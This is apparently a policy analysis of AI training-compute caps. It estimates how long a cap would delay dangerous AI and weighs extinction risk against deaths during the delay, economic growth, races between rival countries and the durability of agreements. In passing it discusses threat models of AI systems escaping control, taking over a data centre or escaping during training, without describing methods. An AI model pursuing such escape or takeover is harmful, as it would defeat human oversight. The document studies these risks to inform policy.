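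Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times the training compute makes a model's time horizon about 2.8 times as long. This finding is more specific to loss of control, because an AI system would need to carry out long tasks on its own to take over a data centre or develop its successor. None of the models in their study could do either, so the relationship might be different for models that could.

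Small and specialised models can be dangerous in other ways. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting level for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general level, because officials feared that such models could help someone design a pathogen. This precaution does not show that any particular model was dangerous. But a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP would not prevent someone from training a harmful biological model with 10²³ FLOP.

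General models can also become more capable without a large training run. The small DeepSeek model more than tripled its score on a mathematics test by learning from a larger model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as using five to 20 times the training compute would. If that holds for time horizons, two models with the same pre-training compute could differ two- to fourfold in the length of the tasks they can complete.

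Training compute seems a good enough proxy for a cap meant to delay the first general system capable of escaping control, as long as regulators allow for improvements after pre-training. It is a poor guide to the risks from biological tools, which Heim and Koessler would leave partly to other laws. A government worried mainly about engineered pandemics should not count on a training cap to reduce that risk by much.

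### How a cap could raise the risk

The usual fear is that a cap would let a less careful developer take the lead. In a simple race between two countries that Carlsmith describes, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if the more careful country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly.

Suppose that the careful country would win a race, but would lose if it slowed down alone. If q is the probability that the rival also slows down, then

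risk after slowing down = 10q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 50q

This is below 50 percent whenever q is greater than 0.2, so with these numbers the careful country reduces the risk of extinction by slowing down if there is more than a one-in-five chance that its rival will follow. If the rival's version were certain to cause extinction, that chance would have to be above about 56 percent.

The calculation leaves out who would control a superintelligence that did not cause extinction. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that an authoritarian government could use AI to make its power permanent. A country might reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of extinction to prevent this, and Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. The calculation also assumes that the careful country loses its lead by slowing down, which might not happen if the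 delay is short.

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI models without building any, as aviation officials certify aircraft that private companies make. This is harder between rival countries. An international inspector would need to know how a new American model worked to judge whether it was safe, and the US would fear that the inspector might pass the details to China. Governments might respond by combining their research in a single project, or one country might use military force to impose limits on the rest. Either way, very few people could end up controlling the most powerful AI.

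A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever could destroy much of the same value as a loss of human control over AI, even though humans would still control the AI. If a cap would make such a dictatorship more likely, a government using the decision rule should count that against the cap.

Racing can also concentrate power in whichever company or government wins. According to Hamamoto, Lifland puts the chance of a great future at 10 percent if the US races and 42 percent under the agreement with China. Dividing these by the chances of avoiding AI takeover, 25 and 72 percent, gives 40 and 58 percent. So in Lifland's judgement, even when AI does not take over, the future is more likely to go well under the agreement. The agreement is designed to prevent a monopoly, with published research and dozens of companies near the frontier. A compute cap without these provisions could slow AI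 just as much and still leave a few companies or one government in control of it.

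## Counting what is lost when capability arrives later

The decision rule also includes L, the loss from each year that a cap delays more capable AI. Estimates of L depend heavily on whose lives count. If only people now alive count, the loss from a year's delay could be nearly 1 percent of what a catastrophe would destroy. If all future generations count equally, the fraction is closer to a billionth.

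### What a cap takes away and what it leaves

A training cap prevents stronger future models but leaves existing ones available. Rodriguez (2026) of 80,000 Hours points out that businesses could keep finding new uses for existing models.

Delaying stronger AI by D years loses about (w₁ − w₀) × D, where w₁ is the value of a year with stronger AI and w₀ is the value of a year with only the existing models. Getting more out of existing models raises w₀ and so reduces the loss. Better harnesses and longer reasoning might double or triple what a fixed model can do, and w₀ could also rise as businesses reorganise their work around AI, which many have barely begun to do.

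How much value remains unused is very uncertain. Rodriguez thinks people are nowhere near making the most of today's models, but she gives no figure. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asks how much economic growth would fall over one year, five years or longer if frontier training stopped but anyone could download models as strong as the best of September 2026. Teams could still adjust those models with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year, improve the software around them and build new kinds of company. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of the question.

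Any estimate of what is lost under a cap would involve guessing both what businesses will eventually do with current models and what the models held back by the cap would have added. Figures on present use are not enough to determine either. For example, a hospital may get little from AI today because it needs a better model, or just because it hasn't yet connected its current model to its records, and a cap would hurt it only in the first case.

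Some caps would also free compute for customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute frees 49 percent of the total. If all of that went to customers, their share would rise from 19 to 68 percent, a 3.6-fold increase. Customers would not value the larger share 3.6 times as highly, because they already pay for the uses that matter most to them. Some of the freed compute would probably go to safety research instead. A limit on single training runs would free much less, since final runs take only a small part of research compute.

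### Deaths during a delay

The most serious loss is probably in medicine, and the number of people who die each year sets a rough upper limit on it. INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations estimates from the French demographic institute, puts the world's population at 8.30 billion and the death rate at 7.7 per 1,000 a year, which is about 64 million deaths a year.

If advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would result in 64 million more deaths. A 0.77 percent chance of everyone dying would result in the same number of deaths on average. So if every death counts equally and only people now alive matter, a cap is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than 0.77 percentage points for each year of delay.

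AI would not prevent every death, since some people die in wars and accidents, and many die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat. The required cut in existential risk falls to about 0.38 percentage points per year of delay if AI would prevent half of all deaths, and to about 0.08 if it would prevent a tenth.

Slow clinical trials do not necessarily reduce the loss. If a new drug takes ten years to test and distribute, finding it a year later still means patients get it a year later, and as many people miss out as if testing were quick. The loss is smaller only if something else is holding treatments back, such as a shortage of places in trials.

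Age matters too, because most people who die are old. Suppose AI cures some diseases but does not affect ageing, so that the average person it saves gains ten years. The average person alive has about 40 years left. A death during the delay then takes away a quarter as many years as a death in a catastrophe, and the required cut falls from 0.77 to 0.19 points. If AI could stop ageing, a 75-year-old who died during the delay would lose about as many years as a 25-year-old, and the required cut would stay at 0.77 points.

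Discounting, or giving less weight to years further in the future, narrows the gap between old and young. At 3 percent a year, ten more years of life count as 8.6 and 40 count as 23.3. The death of someone with ten years left then counts for 37 percent of an average death instead of 25 percent, which raises the required cut from 0.19 to 0.29 points.

The figure of 0.77 is an upper limit on deaths but not on everything people would lose. If AI also made life better, the survivors would lose something by waiting as well. Let a year of life after advanced AI be worth k times a year now, let ρ be the discount rate, and let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after. When the remaining risk of catastrophe is small, the required cut per year of delay is

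m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/k

If life is no better (k = 1), the discount rate cancels out and the cut equals the fall in the death rate. The cut is about 2.2 points if life is twice as good, the death rate falls almost to zero and people discount at 3 percent. Under the same assumptions, a person with no discount rate would require a cut of only about 0.7 points. A high L can therefore come from impatience for a much better life as well as from deaths.

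### The best delay for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when AI should arrive if we count only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing AI to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it.

His simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

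(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. But a cap only delays superintelligence, so that threshold has little bearing on whether to impose a cap.

Bostrom's timing model is more relevant. The risk starts at p₀ and safety research removes a constant fraction g of it each year, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. The delay that maximises expected years of life is

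t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Bostrom sets m₀, the annual death rate, at 2.5 percent, because a constant rate of 1 in 40 gives people 40 more years on average. Real death rates are low for the young and rise steeply with age, so only 0.77 percent of people die in a year. His model therefore overstates deaths at the start of a delay by a factor of more than three. The table applies his formula with both rates, assuming safety research removes 20 percent of the remaining risk each year.

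| Risk if launched now | Best delay at 2.5% mortality (years) | Best delay at 0.77% mortality (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 12.6 |
| 80% | 9.4 | 14.7 |

With the real death rate, the best delay is about five years longer in most rows. People would launch when the risk had fallen to 3 percent instead of about 10 percent. The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

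The result also depends on how fast safety research reduces risk. A short wait is enough if research reduces risk very quickly, and waiting is pointless if it barely reduces risk at all. Long delays make sense at rates between these two, when the initial risk is high. Bostrom's more detailed models add discounting, better quality of life and risk aversion, and the best delay in them is usually still no more than a few years.

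Bostrom's argument about when to delay challenges a training cap more directly. He expects moderate safety progress before human-level AI exists and a burst of it afterwards, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In several of his scenarios, the best policy is to speed up early development and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A cap that slows training now would put the delay in the early stage instead.

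That advice assumes a company can safely hold a finished system while studying it. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe happens at launch. If the system could escape during training, or while the company was using it for research, a pause before launch would come too late. A company with poor security might also have the system stolen during the pause. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong in practice, and he does not recommend a particular policy.

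Some people lose more from a delay than others. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay. He rejects the opposite view, that a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, arguing that people dislike old age mainly for the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

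Older people disagree about the risk. The Swedish mathematician Häggström, who is 58, worries in *Full speed ahead* that AI will kill him before he is 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Counting future generations

More than 20 years earlier, Bostrom (2003) had asked the same question in *Astronomical Waste* for everyone who might ever live. He first estimated the loss from delay. The supercluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way has about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, every century of delay in settling them would mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

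But galaxies last for billions of years. A one-year delay loses about a billionth of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the decision rule, L/V is about one in a billion, so each year of delay must cut existential risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The mortality calculation for people now alive required a cut nearly eight million times larger.

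On this view, the main danger of a delay is that some other catastrophe happens first. On Carlsmith's estimate, a delay would have to reduce AI risk by 0.1 points a year to offset this danger, far more than it would need to offset the lost time itself. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by Binder (2021), weighs the danger of waiting against the risk from AI. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent, and found that selfish people should accept even more, because they will die anyway and so gain more from speed.

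*Astronomical Waste* gives full weight to people who do not yet exist and to the very distant future. Even a small discount rate overturns its argument. At 1 percent a year, delaying the whole future by a year makes it worth 1 percent less, so the delay would have to cut existential risk by about one percentage point to be worthwhile, which is more than the limit based on deaths alone. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because it harms people who already exist would also reject the argument. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that such a person has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

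Bostrom does not claim the narrower view is correct. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic called its calculations technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people could be one part of a more plausible moral view. Even a modest concern for future generations changes the result a lot. If a government values them nine times as much as everyone now alive, and they lose almost nothing from a year's delay, V is ten times larger and the required cut falls from 0.77 to about 0.08 points. Other existential risks would then matter about as much as the deaths.

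### Growth and aversion to risk

Economists can include income as well as lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this in two papers. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises the growth of consumption from 2 to 10 percent a year but might cause extinction. People's wellbeing depends on their consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

The coefficient γ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. Jones sets it so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with American estimates of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

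If γ is 2 and consumption today is 1, ū has to be 7, so wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. People who value their lives this highly would not risk much for more consumption. When γ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm and wellbeing has no ceiling, so large gambles look better.

In Jones's first model, people choose how long to run an AI that carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. If γ is 1, they run it for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they never start.

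In his second model, the risk occurs once, when people adopt AI, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking compared with never adopting it. Evaluating a cap requires comparing adoption now with adoption a year later. His equations can also be used for this, if consumption grows at 2 percent during the extra year and at 10 percent afterwards. The table shows both results, with the yearly death rate either staying at 1 percent or falling to 0.5 percent. The figures for a year's delay assume that the remaining risk is small.

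| Risk aversion (γ) | Highest risk worth taking, same death rate | Required cut per year of delay, same death rate | Highest risk worth taking, halved death rate | Required cut per year of delay, halved death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 0.71 points | 57% | 1.11 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.20 points | 29% | 0.65 points |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.11 points | 26.5% | 0.59 points |

Someone who would accept a 29 percent existential risk rather than give up AI forever can still have reason to support a cap. With the same values, that person should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk by more than 0.65 percentage points, because waiting a year for AI is a much smaller loss than never having it.

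For γ of 2 or 3, longer lives account for most of the loss. Halving the death rate adds 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points to the required cut, close to the 0.5% of people AI would save each year. Faster growth alone accounts for only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Jones finds γ of 1 or less unappealing, because people would then accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

His results for people who care more about the future seem to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. With a very low discount rate, infinite consumption and a halved death rate, he finds that a risk of about 90 percent is worth taking. In the same case, however, a year's delay is justified if it cuts the risk by only about 0.5 percentage points. The threshold is that high because the birth rate in his model stays the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a year's delay leaves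 it permanently half a percent smaller. If the population eventually reached a natural limit, as in *Astronomical Waste*, a delay would lose far less.

Jones's model leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden's (2024) *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends the model to pauses. Houlden corrected the calculations in August 2025 after finding an error in the code, and in the new version pausing is the better choice under some assumptions.

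Jones's second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), puts the value of safety in money. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. At that rate, a year's delay that cost each American $8,500, a tenth of GDP per person, would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 0.085 percentage points. These figures are for Americans, and poorer people might reasonably accept more risk because they gain more from extra income.

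Jones's paper studies spending on safety rather than caps. In the baseline case, existential risk is 1 percent and spending can at most halve it. Counting only people now alive, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is too small or the spending achieves too little.

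That is a very large sum for reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point, and a cap that achieved the same reduction at a lower cost would be good value by this standard. But the comparison would count against a cap if governments could achieve the same reduction by funding research and security, because they would then have no reason to delay the benefits of AI. A cap has to reduce risk in ways that money alone cannot, for example by giving researchers more time with each generation of models.

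### Competition between companies

A slowdown could also protect the companies already ahead. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report from September 2026, quotes several smaller developers who fear this. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, co-founder of Canada's Cohere, says a slowdown that companies arranged privately would favour the few with the most compute, money and customers.

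Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. The plaintiffs say their paid subscriptions will improve more slowly as a result. A legal cap would not require a private agreement, but customers would still get weaker products if competition declined.

The loss to society would be smaller than the loss to the smaller companies. When a dominant company raises its prices, much of the extra money moves from its customers to its owners. L increases only by the value of the services customers stop buying and the improvements rivals would have made.

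Bellamy's fear applies more to a ban on all new training than to most caps. Under a uniform limit on the size of training runs, his institute could keep building larger models until it reached the limit, where the leaders would already be. A cap on the leaders alone would narrow the gap more directly. Rodriguez estimates that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month on it. At that rate, a developer six months behind would catch up after six months, or somewhat later if it depends on copying the leaders.

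A limit on the share of compute used for research would help small companies least, because the largest companies would keep their research lead and could use the freed chips to lower their prices. Customers would benefit at first, but a company like Cohere might find it harder to survive.

Exempting smaller developers would also limit the useful delay to the time they lag behind the leaders, as with Chinese companies outside the cap. The exemption would have to end before they reached the dangerous level. A fixed limit on training compute would end it without a separate rule, because the limit would apply to a small company once its training runs were large enough.

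## Combining the estimates and testing the assumptions

We can now combine the estimates in one calculation, using illustrative inputs. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 1,000 times today's effective compute, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year without a cap. Suppose also that a worldwide cap holds those runs at today's size but lets companies experiment as much as they like, so algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at its old rate.

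### The delay from a worldwide cap

Let M be the growth in effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. With g_T and g_A again standing for the yearly growth of training compute and efficiency,

years without a cap = ln M / (ln g_T + ln g_A)

years with a cap = ln M / ln g_A

If efficiency triples every year, the dangerous level arrives after 2.6 years (6.91/2.71) without a cap and 6.3 years (6.91/1.10) with one, a delay of 3.7 years. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of efficiency growth and rounds only the final results.

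| Efficiency growth per year | Years without a cap | Years with a cap | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.6 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 6× | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 16× | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 60× | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The last two rows use the rates at which followers catch up with existing models, so they probably understate the delay before anyone builds the first dangerous model. Even a single study of frontier models leaves a wide range. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from time horizons that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, which would make the delay three years. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from about twofold, which would make the delay seven years, to 37-fold, which would make it seven months.

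Fast efficiency growth shortens the delay because compute matters less and because danger arrives sooner with or without a cap. People who agree on when danger would arrive without a cap therefore disagree less about the delay. If they all expect it in 2.6 years, the delay is 3.7 years at threefold efficiency growth and 1.0 year at sixtyfold.

The delay also depends on how far away the dangerous level is. In the threefold case, the delay is about 1.5 times the number of years that remained when the cap began. It is 2.5 years if the dangerous level is 100 times today's effective compute, and five years if it is 10,000 times. Each year that governments wait before imposing the cap shortens the delay by a year and a half.

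### How the cap changes research

The threefold case assumes that the cap does not affect research. The next table changes that assumption. In that table, "rises by half" and "halves" refer to the logarithmic rate of efficiency growth.

| Efficiency growth under the cap | Growth per year | Years with a cap | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by half, as companies shift effort to algorithms | 5.2× | 4.2 | 1.6 |
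| Stays the same | 3× | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Falls to the rate in the small-model training contest | 2.2× | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| Halves, as companies lose compute for experiments | 1.7× | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Loses 88 percent, the share that depended on scale | 1.14× | 52 | 50 |

If companies shift effort to algorithms but also lose compute for experiments, the two effects partly cancel. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress by half and then halving it leaves growth of 2.3-fold a year and a delay of 5.8 years.

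The last row is an extreme case, because scale-dependent methods also help small runs and a cap would push researchers to look for other methods that work within the limit.

A cap that froze all research compute could slow progress even more. If only experiment compute drives research, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, and ideas get harder to find at the rate used earlier (b = 1), a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take about 900 years. If the number of researchers also matters and keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, it would take roughly 20 years. Neither figure is reliable enough to plan on, but the gap between them shows that a small change in the theory of research can matter more than whether efficiency grows threefold or sixfold.

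AI's own contribution to research, by contrast, would shorten the delay. If it raises the logarithmic rate of efficiency growth steadily as models improve, until the rate has doubled at the dangerous level, the delay falls from 3.7 to 2.2 years. If the rate triples, the delay is 1.6 years. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback is strengthening, so a delay estimated from today's research could be too long if the cap lasts several years.

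### A cap that binds only American companies

Lifland and colleagues think domestic action can gain at most a year or so. If the limit is one year, most of the disagreement about efficiency doesn't affect the estimate, because the cap gains the full year whenever efficiency grows less than about 14-fold annually. In the first table, only the 16-fold and 60-fold cases fall short, at 0.9 and 0.5 years.

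In the threefold case, however, American companies would reach the dangerous level 3.7 years late and a Chinese company only one year late. To delay the dangerous level by a year and still reach it first, the United States would have to lift the cap early. Compute accounts for 59% of progress, so each year under the cap delays progress by 0.59 years, and a one-year delay takes about 20 months of capping. This assumes that progress resumes at its old rate once the cap is lifted, with no catching up.

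A one-year limit could be too pessimistic. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. This help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In this scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and it never catches a leader that keeps moving at least that fast. Capped American companies would progress at 41 percent of their old pace, so they would stay ahead.

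That 13 percent is hard to believe for China. In Gan's model, the leader would be that slow with only 1.7 percent of its compute, but estimates of America's compute advantage put Chinese companies at 6 to 29 percent of the American level. In another version of the model, the follower keeps pace entirely through its own research and catches up with a stopped leader in six months. A year is a reasonable middle value for a unilateral cap, but it could easily be off by half a year.

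### Two assessors

The decision rule compares the risk removed per year with the loss per year, so the length of the delay cancels out unless later years achieve less than earlier ones. Two people can therefore disagree widely about how fast algorithmic efficiency grows and still reach the same verdict on a cap.

Ana and Ben are two invented assessors. Ana thinks AI carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe and that a year's delay removes five percentage points, close to what Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* imply. Ben puts the total risk at 1 percent and thinks a year's delay removes a tenth of it, or 0.1 points. Both start by counting only people now alive and assuming that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A cap then has to remove 0.77 points of risk for each year of delay to break even.

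Ana's figure is more than six times the requirement. Because she thinks catastrophe is likely anyway, the exact version of the rule lowers her requirement further, to 0.23 points. Ben's figure is just over an eighth of his requirement, so he should oppose the cap. He would change his mind if he thought AI would prevent less than about 13 percent of deaths and bring no other large benefit.

Ben thinks a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, while Ana thinks it removes a fifteenth. They disagree about the cap because they start from different estimates of the risk. The table shows the smallest fraction of the risk that a one-year delay must remove to be worthwhile.

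| Risk without a cap | If only people now alive count | If future people count nine times as much as everyone now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Gan's earlier paper on risk ceilings cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. It also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25 percent estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. At the median researcher's estimate, a year would have to remove between a fourteenth and a seventh of the risk. That is much less than Ben would need, and well within what people who work on AI safety think possible. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 64 percent of the danger from all later models. He fitted that figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements, so, like Ben's tenth,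 it is not a measurement.

Counting future generations can reverse Ben's verdict. At the ninefold weight, the requirement falls to 0.077 points a year, just below his figure of 0.1. On the view in *Astronomical Waste*, his figure is about a million times the requirement. Bostrom left that view out of his later timing model, and he advises readers not to fixate on that model's specific numbers.

But someone who counts future generations should also count other existential risks during the delay. If these amount to 0.1 points a year, as Carlsmith suggests, and safe AI would eliminate them, they offset the cap's whole benefit on Ben's estimates. He would then oppose the cap again at the ninefold weight, and be almost exactly indifferent on the *Astronomical Waste* view. Counting future people gives him a clear reason to support a cap only if he doubts that AI would much reduce the risks from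 pandemics and nuclear war.

The length of the delay also matters to Ben, because he thinks each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk. That averages 0.087 points a year over 3.7 years, which is still enough at the ninefold weight if he ignores other existential risks, but only 0.065 over ten years, which is too little. Ana's estimate also limits the delay, because removing five points a year from 75 percent would bring the risk to zero after 15 years.

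### Risk that the cap creates

A cap may also add risk, for example by putting a less careful developer in front. If it adds q in total, removes r per year and has to remove b per year to make up for the lost benefits, it is worthwhile when

q < (r − b) × D

For a one-year delay, Ana's limit is 5 − 0.77, or about 4.2 percentage points. In the race Carlsmith describes, a victory by the less careful country adds ten percentage points to the risk of extinction. With an increase that large, Ana should oppose the cap if she thinks it has more than a 42 percent chance of handing that country the lead.

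Even if Ben uses the ninefold weight for future people and ignores other existential risks, an added risk of just 0.023 percentage points would cancel the benefit he estimates from the cap. If he thinks a less careful developer's system would carry a 2 percent risk instead of 1 percent, a 2.3 percent chance of that developer taking the lead is enough to make the cap a mistake.

*Agreements Have a Clock* is the closest published test of this added risk. Gan simulates a leading country that slows down while its rival races. The simulation runs from when AI can fully automate coding until it surpasses human experts in every field. In the first column of results, the danger ends when either country reaches that endpoint, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone. In the second, each country's AI remains dangerous until that country reaches it.

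| Policy in the leading country | Risk if one country's success ends the danger | Risk if both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Capability research limited to 5% of compute, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Capability research limited to 0.85% of compute, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
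| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may assist research | 87% | 97% |

In the first column, limiting monthly risk adds 17 points and restricting research to older models adds seven. When Gan leaves the rival out, both policies make the leading country safer. Both slow the leader late in the process, when models are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up at a high capability. Lifland and colleagues prefer late delay for the sake of safety research, but Gan's result suggests that late delay suits an international agreement better than a unilateral cap.

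A stricter compute limit can also lead to higher total risk than a looser one. In the first column, cutting capability research from 5 percent of compute to 0.85 percent raises total risk from 41 to 67 percent, and 64 of those 67 percentage points come from the rival.

The year-long pause with safety research cuts the risk by 51 percentage points in the first column but by only five in the second. The value of the same pause therefore varies tenfold depending on what happens after the first country succeeds, which has nothing to do with compute. The size of both effects also depends on Gan's choice to start from a 75 percent risk for the leading country alone.

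A cap can add risk even without a rival. Gan's paper on risk ceilings separates the danger of using a model, which grows with time, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. If safety research achieves nothing, a limit on research compute leaves the danger of each step unchanged but makes the company use each model for longer. Under that assumption, a limit that causes a one-year delay raises the risk in his scenario by 5.4 points.

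An early 12-month pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points under the same assumption. Chips accumulate during the pause, so afterwards the company passes through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time with each model. This result depends on Gan's assumption that a rapid step is no more dangerous than a slow one, which people who worry about a compute overhang would dispute.

### Which assumptions change the verdict

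The assumptions can be ranked by trying several values of each in every possible combination. The next table shows the results for five assumptions and 48 combinations. Its last column shows how often changing each assumption reverses the verdict when the other four are held fixed.

| Assumption | Values | Cases in which it reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed per year of delay | 5, 1 or 0.1 points | 10 of 16 (63%) |
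| Risk created by the cap | 0 or 0.5 points in total | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Whose lives count | People now alive, or also future people at the ninefold weight | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | All or a tenth | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Efficiency growth | 3× or 16× a year, for a delay of 3.7 or 0.9 years | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Efficiency growth ranks last because a longer delay increases the benefit and the loss in the same proportion. It matters only when the cap creates a fixed risk, which a longer delay spreads over more years. It reverses the verdict in only one case, where each year of delay removes one percentage point of existential risk, the cap itself adds half a point, only people now alive count, and AI would prevent every death. In that case, the cap is worthwhile if the delay is 3.7 years but not if it is 0.9 years.

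The percentages depend on the values in the table. For example, adding Carlsmith's 0.1 points a year for other existential risks would make the cap fail in every case where a year removes only 0.1 points. But the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is large, and its cause does not depend on those values. Better measurements of algorithmic progress would help governments predict how large a cap's effect would be, but would seldom help them decide whether a cap is desirable.

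Gan's paper on risk ceilings offers a partial comparison. It tests policies under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, such as that it is a quarter as productive or that half of what researchers learn becomes useless for stronger models. Gan adjusts each policy to cause a one-year delay. Fixed limits on research compute, with more of it going to safety, reduce the risk in all ten versions, by 15 to 71 points. A monthly limit on risk increases it in four versions, and restricting research to older models increases it in three.

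The seemingly reassuring result for compute limits comes from ten versions that all start from a 75 percent risk and assume productivity of at least a quarter of Gan's main estimate. Ben's tenth a year corresponds to about a tenth of that estimate. If productivity is a hundredth of Gan's estimate, compute limits raise the risk from 75 to 79.6 percent. Gan's comparison also covers only the benefit side of the decision rule.

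### Common errors

The sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut applies to a company that loses compute for experiments, automated researchers and training together, not to one that faces only a limit on single training runs. Applying it to the worldwide cap above would stretch 2.6 years to 15 and give a delay of almost 13 years instead of 3.7. One can check whether the figure applies by asking how many chips a company could still use for experiments. The sixfold figure also compares two companies whose compute has stopped growing, so it is not a slowdown relative to the growth of recent years.

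Displacement is also easy to count twice. The rate of 2.2-fold a year in the small-model contest already includes whatever extra effort the limit on chips caused. Raising it by half for displacement would cut the estimated delay from 6.2 to 3.3 years. If the researchers behind a growth rate were not free to scale up, the rate needs no further allowance for displacement, so one should check this before adjusting it.

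Using catch-up rates for frontier progress causes a different error, which can even produce a negative delay. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a cap, and someone uses the 16-fold catch-up rate for efficiency under the cap, the cap appears to bring the dangerous level three weeks closer. Any estimate in which a freeze on compute speeds up AI without a stated reason probably contains this mistake.

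Finally, many estimates depend on the cap lasting until the dangerous level arrives. In the threefold case, governments would have to keep the cap in place for 6.3 years to gain a delay of 3.7 years. If they lift it after two years and progress resumes at its old rate, the delay is 1.2 years. If companies instead catch up at once, there is no delay. An estimate should therefore include how long the cap lasts as well as how much delay it causes.

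Gan's work on agreements shows why lasting that long would be difficult. In his example, two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so the time a secret project would need to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Deterring cheating therefore requires increasingly close monitoring, which after about 19 months costs each country more than the agreement is worth to it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so these durations are not forecasts, but even the longest is less than half the 75 months that the 3.7-year delay requires.
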